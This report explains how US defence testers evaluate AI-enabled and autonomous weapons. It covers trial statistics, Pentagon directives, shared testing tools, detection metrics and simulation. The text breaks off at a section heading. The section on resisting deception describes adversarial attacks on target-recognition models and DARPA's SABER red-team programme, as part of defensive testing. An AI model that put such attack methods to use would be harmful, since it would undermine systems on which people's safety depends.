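# Testing and Evaluating Military AI Over the Next Three to Five Years: New Tools and the Work of Defence Testers

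## Military testing today and why autonomy strains it

Military test and evaluation (T&E) means collecting data on how a weapon, vehicle or command system behaves under stated conditions and judging that data against stated criteria. Engineers, statisticians and serving soldiers do this work on firing ranges, in laboratories and in simulators. Their findings inform decisions on whether to keep developing a system, buy it in quantity or issue it to troops. Commanders also need the findings to know where they should not rely on a system.

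Most of the public record on military testing is American, and the rules come from the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. The testing methods were developed for machines that a person steers or supervises throughout and whose behaviour stays fixed until an engineer changes the design, but autonomous systems depart from both assumptions.

### A guided missile as the simple case

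Some infantry missiles home in on the heat of a vehicle. The gunner picks out a tank, locks the missile's seeker on it and fires, and the missile then steers itself to the target. The specification for such a missile might require the seeker to lock on to a tank-sized heat source at four kilometres.

Developmental testing takes place during design and engineering to find faults and check that the missile meets its specification. Engineers set the seeker on a bench in front of a heat source, carry it under a helicopter to see what it tracks, and then fire a few instrumented missiles on a range. If a fin sticks, they redesign it and test again. Operational testing is closer to combat conditions, with ordinarily trained soldiers firing production missiles at night and through smoke, at targets that use decoys. The testers want to know whether a unit with this missile can stop tanks (effectiveness)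 and whether it can carry, maintain and operate the missile in the field (suitability). In the United States, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, while a separate official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing.

Both kinds of testing include verification and validation. Verification checks that engineers built the missile to its specification, for example that its seeker locks on at four kilometres. Validation checks that the missile is right for its intended use. A missile can pass verification and still fail validation, for instance if enemy tanks open fire from five kilometres. Simulations need the same two checks, because a computer model of the missile's flight may solve its equations correctly and still predict miss distances that no real firing reproduces.

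An assurance case brings the results together as evidence for a claim about the system, with an argument linking the two. For the missile, the claim might be that a trained crew hits a moving tank nine times in ten at up to four kilometres, by day or night, in temperate country. These conditions are the operating envelope, the range within which the claim is meant to hold. The evidence might be forty firings in a desert, all with one test article, meaning the exact version of the missile on trial. The tester then has to argue that desert firings support a claim about temperate country, perhaps because the seeker depends only on the temperature contrast between tank and background, and the bench tests covered every contrast that a temperate climate produces. A critic can then challenge that reasoning directly, for example by asking about a tank with a cooled exhaust.

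### What live trials can prove

Testers have to rely heavily on the argument because live trials prove less than people expect. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials without a failure to bring this chance down to 5% or less, which means (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). A single failure raises the required number of trials by more than half.

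| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Reliable systems can also fail this test. A missile with a true failure rate of one in a hundred has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 firings, so a programme that budgeted for exactly 59 would often be unable to make the claim it had hoped to make.

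The trials must be representative as well as independent, and representativeness is harder to achieve. If testers spread 299 failure-free trials evenly over ten kinds of terrain, they have about thirty in each, and thirty failure-free trials support only the claim that the failure rate in that terrain is below roughly 9.5%. In war, the enemy also influences the conditions and will look for those in which the weapon performs badly. Testers have no fixed population of situations from which to draw a fair sample.

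Physics helps engineers predict much of how a missile will perform in conditions they have not tested. The seeker's performance depends on a few measurable quantities and usually changes smoothly as they vary, so engineers who have tested it at two and four kilometres can reasonably estimate how it will perform at three.

### What autonomy adds

An autonomous system is a machine that can carry out a delegated task without continuous human control. Artificial intelligence is one way to do the task. A drone that follows hand-written rules to patrol a fence and flies home when its radio fails has autonomy without any machine learning. Software that marks vehicles in photographs for an analyst may rely heavily on machine learning, but nobody has delegated any action to it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the distinction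 between autonomy and AI as important, though it uses "AI" broadly to cover complex hand-written rules as well as machine learning.

The main legal distinction between weapons is who chooses the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The infantry missile is semi-autonomous because the gunner chose the tank. If its software were changed so that the operator marked out a square of ground and the munition searched it for tanks of a certain model, the weapon would be autonomous, because under the directive a model of tank is too general to count as a specific target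 group. Outside the directive, the terms are less settled. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, warns that different groups use competing definitions and routinely conflate the categories. Testers can avoid this confusion by naming the delegated task in the claim itself.

Autonomy makes testing harder, and the first difficulty with the searching munition is the number of situations it could meet. If ten features of a scene matter (light, weather, ground, clutter, jamming and so on) and each can take three values, there are 59,049 combinations, and running 59 clean trials of each would take about 3.5 million trials. Combinatorial testing partly solves this problem. Testers choose trials so that every pair of values from different features occurs together at least once, which takes fewer than twenty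 trials in this example. These trials are good at exposing faults that two conditions cause jointly, but they do not give a failure rate and can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

Opaque components also make autonomous systems harder to test. Engineers could interpolate between results at two and four kilometres because performance changed smoothly with distance. They cannot assume such smoothness in a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data rather than from written rules. It may recognise a tank in sun and in snow but miss it in slush. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists such black-box components among the chief difficulties because they leave performance in untested scenarios unknown.

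Every software release requires more testing. A new version is, strictly, a new test article, so 299 clean trials of the old version are evidence only about that version. Testers therefore do regression testing, repeating earlier tests to check that the update hasn't broken anything that worked. A programme that issued an update every month and repeated all 299 trials each time would need 3,588 trials a year. No live range programme will do that for an expensive weapon, so somebody has to argue that part of the old evidence still applies, for example because engineers isolated the changed code from the code that controls the warhead.

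Requirements cause problems before any test begins. Testers can check whether a munition meets the requirement "Lock at four kilometres", but two competent testers could watch the same flight and disagree about whether it met the requirement "Search the area and avoid endangering civilians". The Department of Defense describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, subjective or untestable. Human operators used to make up for such vagueness. For example, a gunner who sees a bus behind the tank holds fire even if the specification does not cover that situation. When an operator no longer has continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester, according to the guidebook.

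### The American rules in force

DoD Instruction 5000.89, of November 2020, is the department's general rule on test and evaluation. Two other documents add requirements for the systems at issue here. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It leaves out unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything else that is not a weapon system, so a command-staff planning tool falls outside it. DoD Manual 5000.101 covers the operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems generally, armed or not. (Live fire testing examines how well a weapon destroys its target and how well a platform survives a hit.)

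The testing section of the Department of Defense directive applies whichever acquisition route a programme takes, and whether or not the central test offices oversee it. It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing, with analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an adversary who adapts, and that it will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended or else break off or request operator input. Minimising failure, under the directive, means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds. The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence", so a test director cannot use it to choose between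 299 trials and 2,995.

The directive is more concrete about changes made after the first operational test. It describes a weapon's behaviour using operating states and a state transition matrix, a table of which state can follow which. The searching munition's states might be search, track, attack and abort. If engineers add a state in which it waits for better light, the operational test director can order tests of that state. If they let the munition go straight from search to attack, they have changed the matrix, and the whole weapon may need a new operational test. In every case the programme must check that critical safety features have not degraded, using automated tools wherever feasible.

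This scheme suits hand-written logic better than learned behaviour. If engineers retrain the part of a munition that recognises tanks, it will pick out somewhat different vehicles even though every state and transition is unchanged. The general requirement for "appropriate" testing of any further change still covers such retraining, but how much testing is appropriate remains a matter of judgement.

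The directive also requires the service that owns the weapon to provide for monitoring after fielding, so that it notices when a change in the design or operating environment calls for more testing. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt class (mostly supervised defensive systems). At the second review, they must confirm that monitoring is in place. A variant needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the testing section. Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section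 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Outsiders can say little about how strictly officials apply these rules because the department has disclosed little about which weapons went through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, took effect in December 2024 and goes further into method. Its most useful provision divides the data into four sets. Developers train a model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test dataset, from the developers, who therefore cannot fit the model to it, even unknowingly. This dataset shares no items with the other three and represents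 operational conditions. It also includes examples unlike anything in the training data and allows for erroneous inputs. The testers are to enlarge it over time.

Besides good scores on data, the manual requires testers to evaluate the model inside the complete system, on the hardware that will run it and with the people who will use it. One reason is that engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and the compressed version may behave differently. Another is that the same training data can, by chance, yield different models on different training runs. Operational testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue after the system enters service.

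The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because its test procedures are the most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents. The department acknowledges this large gap and promises to extend the manual when test procedures for those techniques mature. Until then, operational testers have no dedicated manual for systems such as a command-post language model or an aircraft that learned to fly by trial and reward.

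### A directive under revision

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 needed updating. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and called for annual reviews after that. American officials were still revising the 2023 directive later in September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version available to outsiders.

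It is unclear whether the revision will loosen or tighten testing. In the same memorandum, the White House tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and demands rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Senator Ruben Gallego took the first phrase as a warning. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, he asked what measures would offset the risk if the revision compressed testing, and argued that an adversary might deliberately provoke friendly-fire or civilian-harm incidents with hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). There are signs of looser rules abroad. Adevărul reports that American and Russian pressure at United Nations talks in Geneva in September led to the removal of a draft requirement that autonomous weapons function predictably and safely. That draft concerned international rules, however, and the Pentagon may set different requirements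 for its own programmes.

The yearly review may matter more to testers than any single edit to the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. For a programme that starts in late 2026, the directive would be reviewed three to five times by 2029 to 2031. The programme's testers will want to record raw data, software versions and test conditions so that they can reassess the results under new criteria, because repeating the trials would cost far more.

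The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline of 3 October for standard methods of testing AI in national security systems. The methods go first to White House officials for review and are then to be published "where appropriate", so some may never become public. The White House also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

### From stages to continuous testing

The rules do not set out how a test team should test in practice. The September 2025 guidebook is the developmental testers' fullest attempt to provide that guidance. It is advisory, and the Department of Defense wrote it mainly for independent government test teams. It covers autonomous machines that act physically in the world, but not decision aids that only inform a human.

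The guidebook's central proposal is to treat developmental testing as a continuum. Traditionally, the contractor tests first, then the government's developmental testers, then the operational testers, with a handover at each milestone. In the guidebook's process, testers break the mission into tasks and the system into components, test these repeatedly as they mature, and combine the evidence from the first computer models to tests after the military accepts the system.

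Simulated flights cost little, so testers can run thousands of them to look for conditions in which the munition does not behave as intended. They then use a few live flights, which are more accurate but more expensive, to test those conditions and some ordinary ones for comparison. The results show the simulation gap, which is the difference between how the system behaves in simulation and in the real world. Testers use these results to correct the simulator, then repeat the process. Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing falls between simulated and live flights. It combines real platforms, people in simulators and fully simulated forces in one exercise, so a single real drone can face an enemy squadron that exists only in software.

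Three thousand simulated runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% *in the simulator*. They support the same claim about the battlefield only as far as testers have measured how the simulator differs from it. If the simulator renders rain badly, more runs won't give testers any confidence about how the system performs in rain. Alternating between simulation and live trials lets testers use scarce live trials where they can learn the most. But trials aimed at suspected weak spots are no longer a representative sample, so testers can't put the results straight into the formula for a failure rate.

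The guidebook also includes adversarial testing, in which a team tries to make the system fail, and cognitive instrumentation, which is equipment for observing what the autonomy perceived and decided as well as what it did. Runtime assurance uses an onboard monitor that takes over when the autonomy is about to break a safety limit, and task-based certification approves a system for one named task at a time. These last two methods reduce what testers have to prove, which is often more practical when they cannot gather more evidence.

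The guidebook reports that problems "abound" with the realism, availability, analysis, security and adequacy of data, and that measures of how well people and autonomous machines work as a team are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The Department of Defense describes autonomy as an emerging technology and expects to revise the advice. Continuous testing also demands more of test teams than staged testing, and the department has cut staff in its operational test office.

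### Buying software whose output varies

Testers can apply only the criteria that a programme office has written down, and for software those criteria come from the acquisition rules. The Software Acquisition Pathway is the department's route for programmes that consist mainly of custom software, and it favours short development and release cycles. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) of Purdue University followed two hypothetical programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the pathway's planning phase. At each point where a programme must produce a document or make a decision, they assessed whether the governing texts gave explicit, partial or no support for what AI needs.

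Lugo and Davis found a workable foundation for releasing software in increments, for cybersecurity and for testing AI. Direction was weak or absent on governing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain, and handling drift, the loss of performance as conditions diverge from the training data. Supplementary guidance fills some of these gaps, but it sits in separate documents, outside the forms and reviews that programme offices use in their work. Lugo and Davis conclude that offices fall back on inconsistent local interpretation.

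Acceptance criteria, the tests that a delivery must pass before the government takes it, are harder to write for machine-learning systems than for conventional software. For conventional software, a criterion can specify the output required for a given input, and any wrong output is a defect. A system that recognises vehicles will make some errors on the day of delivery and different ones after retraining, so its criterion has to be statistical. It might allow a misidentification rate of no more than 1%, with 95% confidence, over a stated mix of scenes, as measured on data the developer has not seen. Someone must also decide how far performance may drop in service before retraining is required, and which tests the retrained model has to repeat. If the contract does not specify these points, the tester can still measure an error rate but has no agreed figure to judge it against.

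The study's evidence is limited because Lugo and Davis analysed documents as they stood in November 2025 and did not observe programme offices, some of which may have devised good criteria of their own. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a newer instruction on software has since taken effect, on 8 September 2026. Under the AI provisions it describes, programmers who use AI to write code must treat the result as unverified and record which models, versions and significant datasets went into producing or testing software. Such records would help with tracing, but they do not provide a criterion for accepting a system that is itself AI.

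### Three labels and a horizon

It helps to grade tools by the evidence behind them, because a method's inclusion in a manual or guidebook is weak evidence that a test team could rely on it next year. A tool is *in use* if some programme employs it routinely, *demonstrated* if trials have shown that it works, and *proposed* if someone has described or funded it but not yet shown that it works. Official backing does not decide the label. For example, the department's Manual 5000.101 requires a withheld test dataset, but the requirement alone does not show that any particular programme has built one.

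These judgements cover the period from late 2026 to between 2029 and 2031. To become routine by then, a demonstrated tool needs money, trained staff and a programme willing to adopt it, and a proposed tool also needs successful trials first.

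## Target-recognition software: shared tools for testing vision models

The Pentagon's test procedures are most mature for AI that learns from labelled examples, such as software that finds vehicles in aerial images. Its test teams can also use a shared set of software tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Kitware, one of the contractors, says on its *CDAO JATIC* page that programmes had been building their own test tools, with little guarantee that one team's software would work with another's.

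The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs JATIC, asked industry for prototypes on 21 November 2022, as Bennet (2022) reported in *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*. According to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*, the request covered image classification, in which a model names what a picture shows, and object detection, in which it also draws a box around each object.

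### What JATIC contains and whether it still has money

MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) connects the suite's tools by setting a common format for the parts of a test: the data, the alterations to the images, the model and the metric. A tester can therefore swap in a new model without rewriting the rest. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the defence research centre that developed MAITE, explains in *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* that it wanted separately built tools to work together. DataEval examines the test images. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from Kitware, degrades them with blur, haze or noise. XAITK-Saliency highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer.

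Developers were still maintaining the tools in 2026. DataEval (2026) reached version 1.1.0 on 23 August, and NRTK's *v1.0.0* describes that tool's first stable release. In July, CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still directed programmes to JATIC.

The funding is less clear. Both tools' documentation credits CDAO contracts, but that doesn't show that the funding continues. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a commercial summary of budget documents, shows a line that covers AI assurance falling from $9.3 million in fiscal 2025 to a request of zero for 2026. The summary mentions a realignment of funds and does not name JATIC, so the office may have moved the money elsewhere. In September 2026, CDAO's front page listed seven priority projects, none of them JATIC, and no testing or assurance post among the office's leaders. JATIC looks like a low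 priority but does not appear to have been cancelled. Because DataEval and NRTK are open source, a test team that adopts them can keep its own copy, and it would be prudent to do so and to have someone able to maintain it.

### Checking the test images

Suppose a team is testing a detector that finds enemy trucks in images from a small drone. Testers often can't see inside the model or its training data, as Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) points out, so they depend heavily on the quality of their own test images.

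Testers check the labels first. If people mislabelled 3% of the objects, a perfect classifier would score about 97%, and testers couldn't tell from the score whether it had made real mistakes. DataEval flags probable label errors, outliers and duplicates. Duplicates matter because 300 consecutive frames of one parked truck are closer to one trial than to 300, and can't support the failure-rate claims that 299 independent trials would.

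The team then checks coverage, or how well the images represent the conditions in which the drone will fly. A vision model converts each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and images the model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. DataEval measures coverage by the radius of the smallest sphere around an image's embedding that contains a set number of neighbours, for example 20. A large radius means that the test set has few images similar to that one. To measure completeness, DataEval divides the whole embedding space into bins and calculates the fraction that contain at least one image.

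Testers can use these numbers to find thin regions, but not to identify the missing condition. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) at Kitware tried to identify it in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*. They used a vision-language model, which matches pictures with text, to decide whether each image better fitted a description of day or of night. In a set of 964 wildlife-camera pictures, 100 of them taken at night, the model found about 95 of the night pictures and mislabelled only a few day pictures as night. It did slightly better on 1,100 driving images.

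Hashemi and colleagues also sorted the embeddings into six clusters to see which conditions affect the model under test. Of the wildlife pictures taken at night, 79% fell in a single cluster, compared with 60% for winter, the next most concentrated condition. For the driving images, the figures were 81% for night and 50% for rain. Such clustering suggests that the model responds strongly to the condition, but does not prove that accuracy suffers. The method also finds only the gaps that testers think to describe, so if nobody writes a description of trucks under camouflage nets, their absence will go unnoticed.

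### Counting detections and false alarms

Testers score the detector by comparing its boxes with the labelled ones. They divide the area where two boxes overlap by the total area the two cover (intersection over union), and commonly accept a match at 0.5 or more. A matched box is a true positive (TP), a box with no matching target is a false positive (FP), and a missed target is a false negative (FN).

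- Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall or sensitivity, the share of real targets found, is TP / (TP + FN).
- The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The detector gives each box a confidence score, and lowering the alarm threshold finds more trucks but also raises more false alarms. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes, and it is called mAP@50 under the 0.5 overlap rule.

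A truck seen from high altitude looks small, so a detector's score on small objects matters most to a drone unit, and an overall score can hide it. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance images, one version of the RetinaNet detector had a mean average precision (mAP) of 59.5 out of 100 overall, but 83.1 on large objects and 44.0 on small ones.

Buyers set thresholds on these measures. SOFWERX (2025), a technology scout for American special operations forces, published a call for vision models with precision, recall and F1 above 85%. Whether a model meets the precision and F1 thresholds depends heavily on what share of the objects in the test are real targets.

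Take a classifier that is 95% sensitive and 95% specific, so it raises an alarm for 95% of true targets and stays silent for 95% of everything else. If a share *π* of all objects are true targets, then

precision = (sensitivity × *π*) / [sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)].

If 1% of 10,000 objects are true targets, there are 100 targets and 9,900 other objects. The classifier raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 16% of its 590 alarms are correct.

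| True targets among all objects | Alarms that are right | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 16% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 53 |

On a test set in which half the objects are targets, this classifier would score 95% on all three measures and clear the 85% thresholds. In the 1% case, its F1 score would be 28%. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 99% at the same sensitivity. Testers therefore need to report sensitivity and specificity separately, then calculate precision for the shares of targets a unit might encounter. A detector that searches whole images has no natural count of non-targets, so testers usually report its false alarms per image or per flight hour.

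### Checking stated confidence

An operator who sees "truck, 90%" will probably assume that nine such alarms in ten are right. A detector for which this holds at every confidence level is well calibrated. Testers sort the alarms into bins by stated confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its actual accuracy, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy_*b* − confidence_*b*|,

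where *n_b* is the number of alarms in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose 200 alarms carry a confidence of 90% but only 140 are right, while 300 carry 60% and 180 are right. The first bin is 20 percentage points off and the second is exact, so the ECE is (200/500) × 0.20 = 0.08. The operator should also see the result for each bin, because the average of 8 points conceals a much larger error in the alarms that look safest to act on.

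Calibration also depends on the share of objects that are true targets. On a test set with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, a confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the alarm is right. Where only 1% of objects are targets, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 19 to 99, which is again a probability of about 16%. Engineers can correct the stated confidence if they know the new share and if the targets and other objects look much as they did in the test. In combat, the share may be unknown and may vary from place to place.

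### Degrading the images

Drone cameras shake, fog over and lose focus, and collecting labelled images of every such condition would be expensive. NRTK instead simulates these conditions by altering existing images. Its first stable release contains 27 kinds of alteration, including blur, sensor noise, haze and water droplets. Some use a physical model of the camera to reproduce the effects of aperture, vibration and air turbulence.

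A tutorial from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2024) shows the basic procedure, which is to measure mAP on clean images, add random noise, and measure it again. Testers of a truck detector would go further, increasing simulated haze in, say, ten steps and plotting recall at each. Because the trucks and labels stay the same, any change in recall comes from the haze.

Researchers often condense such results into the mean performance under corruption (mPC). For *C* kinds of degradation at *S* levels of severity,

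mPC = [1 / (*C* × *S*)] × Σ performance(*c*, *s*),

summed over every kind *c* and severity *s*. *OD-VIRAT* uses this measure with four kinds of degradation at five severities. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark of tiny aerial targets, recommends separate results because an average can conceal a particular sensor's failures. It has seven kinds of degradation at five severities, each applied to the colour camera, the infrared camera or both, which makes 105 conditions. Its targets measure only 8 to 16 pixels, so a few pixels of blur can affect much of a target. For testers the separate results are more useful. A detector that scores 60% under six kinds of degradation and 5% under motion blur still averages 52%, yet it could be useless on a drone that shakes.

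Simulated haze may not affect a detector as real haze does. According to NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), by February 2026 the developers had verified that the code computes its effects correctly and reproducibly, but were still comparing the results with real degraded images. They call the tests "indicative rather than authoritative" and advise against using them for certification or as the only validation of a model. The default settings assume ordinary colour cameras, and adding blur and then noise may not reproduce the effect of both occurring at once. The page lists conference presentations under "independent validation", but at least one was by Kitware's own staff, so the evidence is less independent than the heading suggests.

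Night is harder to imitate than blur because light sources and shadows change. Hashemi and colleagues used a generative model to turn day images into night ones, keeping the objects in place so that the original labels still applied. They then tested two models, one trained only on real day images and the other on real images of both day and night.

In the wildlife task, which was to tell whether a picture contained an animal, the day-only model had an F1 score of 0.711 on real day images, 0.100 on synthetic night images and less than 0.08 on real night images. The other model scored 0.694, 0.452 and 0.445. The original test set had few night pictures, and a tester who relied on it would have chosen the day-only model, which scored about 0.70 to the other's 0.69, despite its poor results at night. Adding synthetic night images to the set put the other model ahead, at 0.642 to 0.591, and adding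 real ones gave nearly the same result.

The evidence was weaker for object detection, which is closer to the truck problem. With synthetic night images added to the driving set, the two models had mAP@50 scores of 0.403 and 0.417. The ranking was correct, but the gap was narrow, and a test team would want to see it recur in repeated training runs. The better model scored 0.443 when the added night images were real, so the synthetic images understated its performance. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that their generator lost fine detail, although the embedding measures had looked favourable. When they used a generator trained on the wrong dataset, those measures worsened but the driving scores hardly changed. The embedding check is therefore a poor guide to whether synthetic images are good enough for testing a detector.

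The generator also needed real night images for training, so a team that has none can't use this method to create them. The method could save labelling work if a team already has plenty of unlabelled night images.

### Testing resistance to deception

An enemy can look for the particular change that defeats a detector. In the standard mathematical version, the attacker seeks a small change *δ* to an image *x* that maximises the model's error:

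maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *f* is the model, *y* the correct answer, *L* a measure of error and *ε* the largest change allowed. On a battlefield the attacker usually can't edit the image itself and might paint a pattern on the truck's roof instead, which must work from many angles and distances. Testers can report an attack success rate, the number of targets that the detector found before the attack and missed afterwards, divided by the number it found before. A low rate shows only that the attacks they tried did not work.

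Most such experiments have taken place in simulation or in tidy physical settings, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA set up the SABER programme to assess AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. The programme aims to build an exemplary AI red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would, and the tools and methods it needs. DARPA's concerns include physical patterns, corrupted training data and theft of the model. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, said researchers had not fully explored how an adversary could combine such attacks to cause real harm.

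The contractors DARPA selects work together as the red team, and specialists in offensive cyber techniques were welcome to apply, according to the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The team is to attack a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (laser ranging) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras, so fooling one sensor may not be enough. DARPA also planned to vary how much the team knows about the system, because an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate an attack that an outsider would have to find by trial and error.

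Bastian (2025) presented SABER to prospective bidders in March 2025. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the programme is scheduled to run for about two years in four stages, with three-quarters of the time for building the team and its technology and conducting assessments. If it keeps to that schedule, it should end in about 2027.

### Watching for drift in the field

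After a model is fielded, testers can check whether incoming images differ from the test set. Such a difference, called drift, may arise because the season has changed or the unit has moved to another country. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) gave drift and adversaries' adaptation as reasons to monitor AI after fielding.

The tests available in DataEval include Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which compares one quantity at a time. Its statistic is

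*D* = max |*F*_test(*x*) − *F*_field(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of images with a value of *x* or less. If 20% of the test images but 70% of the field images fall below some level of brightness, *D* is at least 0.5. Other tests compare whole embeddings. On such a measure, the wildlife day pictures in the study by Hashemi and colleagues differed from the real night pictures by 0.290, and the synthetic night pictures by only 0.104.

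Drift is a reason to investigate, but it does not measure accuracy. With enough images, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A new camouflage pattern could make trucks much harder to find while barely changing the image's overall statistics, since each truck fills so few pixels. To learn whether accuracy has fallen, someone has to label a sample of the field images and score the detector on them. The sample should include images in which the detector raised no alarm, because some may contain trucks it missed.

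### From component scores to missions

All these measurements concern the model, and its score may be a poor predictor of how a mission will go. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes tests of the AI model, of the model within a larger system, of the system with its human users, and of the whole capability in representative missions against realistic adversaries.

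Suppose the detector finds a truck in 60% of frames and the drone films it for five frames. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%. If whatever hides the truck in one frame hides it in all five, the chance stays at 60%. The detector's per-frame score is the same in both cases, so that score alone doesn't show how likely a mission is to find the truck. The outcome also depends on the operator, who may ignore a correct alert after seeing five false alarms for every correct one.

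Component tests are useful because they show where to run expensive system tests. If recall holds up in light haze but drops sharply at a certain density, the team can schedule flights in haze near that density. RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), two Kitware engineers, make a similar argument in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, though they still call field data the gold standard. Automated search in simulation serves a similar purpose for whole vehicles.

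This argument is a convincing reason to add system tests, but a much weaker reason to drop them. If the simulated haze is milder than real haze, the detector will pass and the team may cancel the flight that would have exposed the failure. The ordinary live flights that testers use to measure the simulation gap help guard against this.

### Maturity and plans

Basic detection scoring is in use. UxSAI, the body seeking models through the SOFWERX call, said it would independently evaluate the selected developers' models on missed detections, false alarms, precision, recall and the tracking of objects between frames. MAITE and DataEval are demonstrated: they are working, maintained software, but their documentation does not show that a weapons programme routinely relies on them. DataEval's latest feature release added support for tracking several objects, according to its change log, which makes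 it better suited to the video that drones produce.

NRTK has been demonstrated as a screening tool, but its realism remains unproven. Its developers plan to add full-motion video and more types of sensor, but the roadmap on their validation page gives dates only into the first half of 2026. Synthetic night images have been demonstrated on two civilian datasets but still need trials with military sensors and small targets. The kind of operational red-teaming that SABER aims for remains a proposal until DARPA shows that its team can do it.

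Routine checks of labels, coverage, calibration and simple degradation are realistic by 2029 even if JATIC loses its funding, because the code is public and the calculations need little computing power. Regular red-teaming is less certain. If SABER finishes in about 2027, the services would have two to four years to find the staff and money to turn one expert team into a resource that ordinary programmes can use.

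## Autonomous vehicles in simulation: automated search for failures

Even an autonomous vehicle with good sensors may make poor decisions, such as taking a route that leaves too little battery for the trip home. Testers look for such mistakes in simulation. They can't simulate every possible mission, so they use software to choose the most informative ones. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed one such program, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), with Pentagon funding.

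In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) tried RAPT on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to reach a goal on the far side of a two-kilometre area, then get to a recovery point before its battery ran out. The area contained three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, and the software could move each one north–south and east–west.

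Six parameters set the obstacles' positions, so trying ten values of each gives a million scenarios. At one minute per run, a single computer would need about 694 days to try them all. Even then the grid would be coarse, because the positions tested for each obstacle would be about 200 metres apart along each axis.

### How the search works

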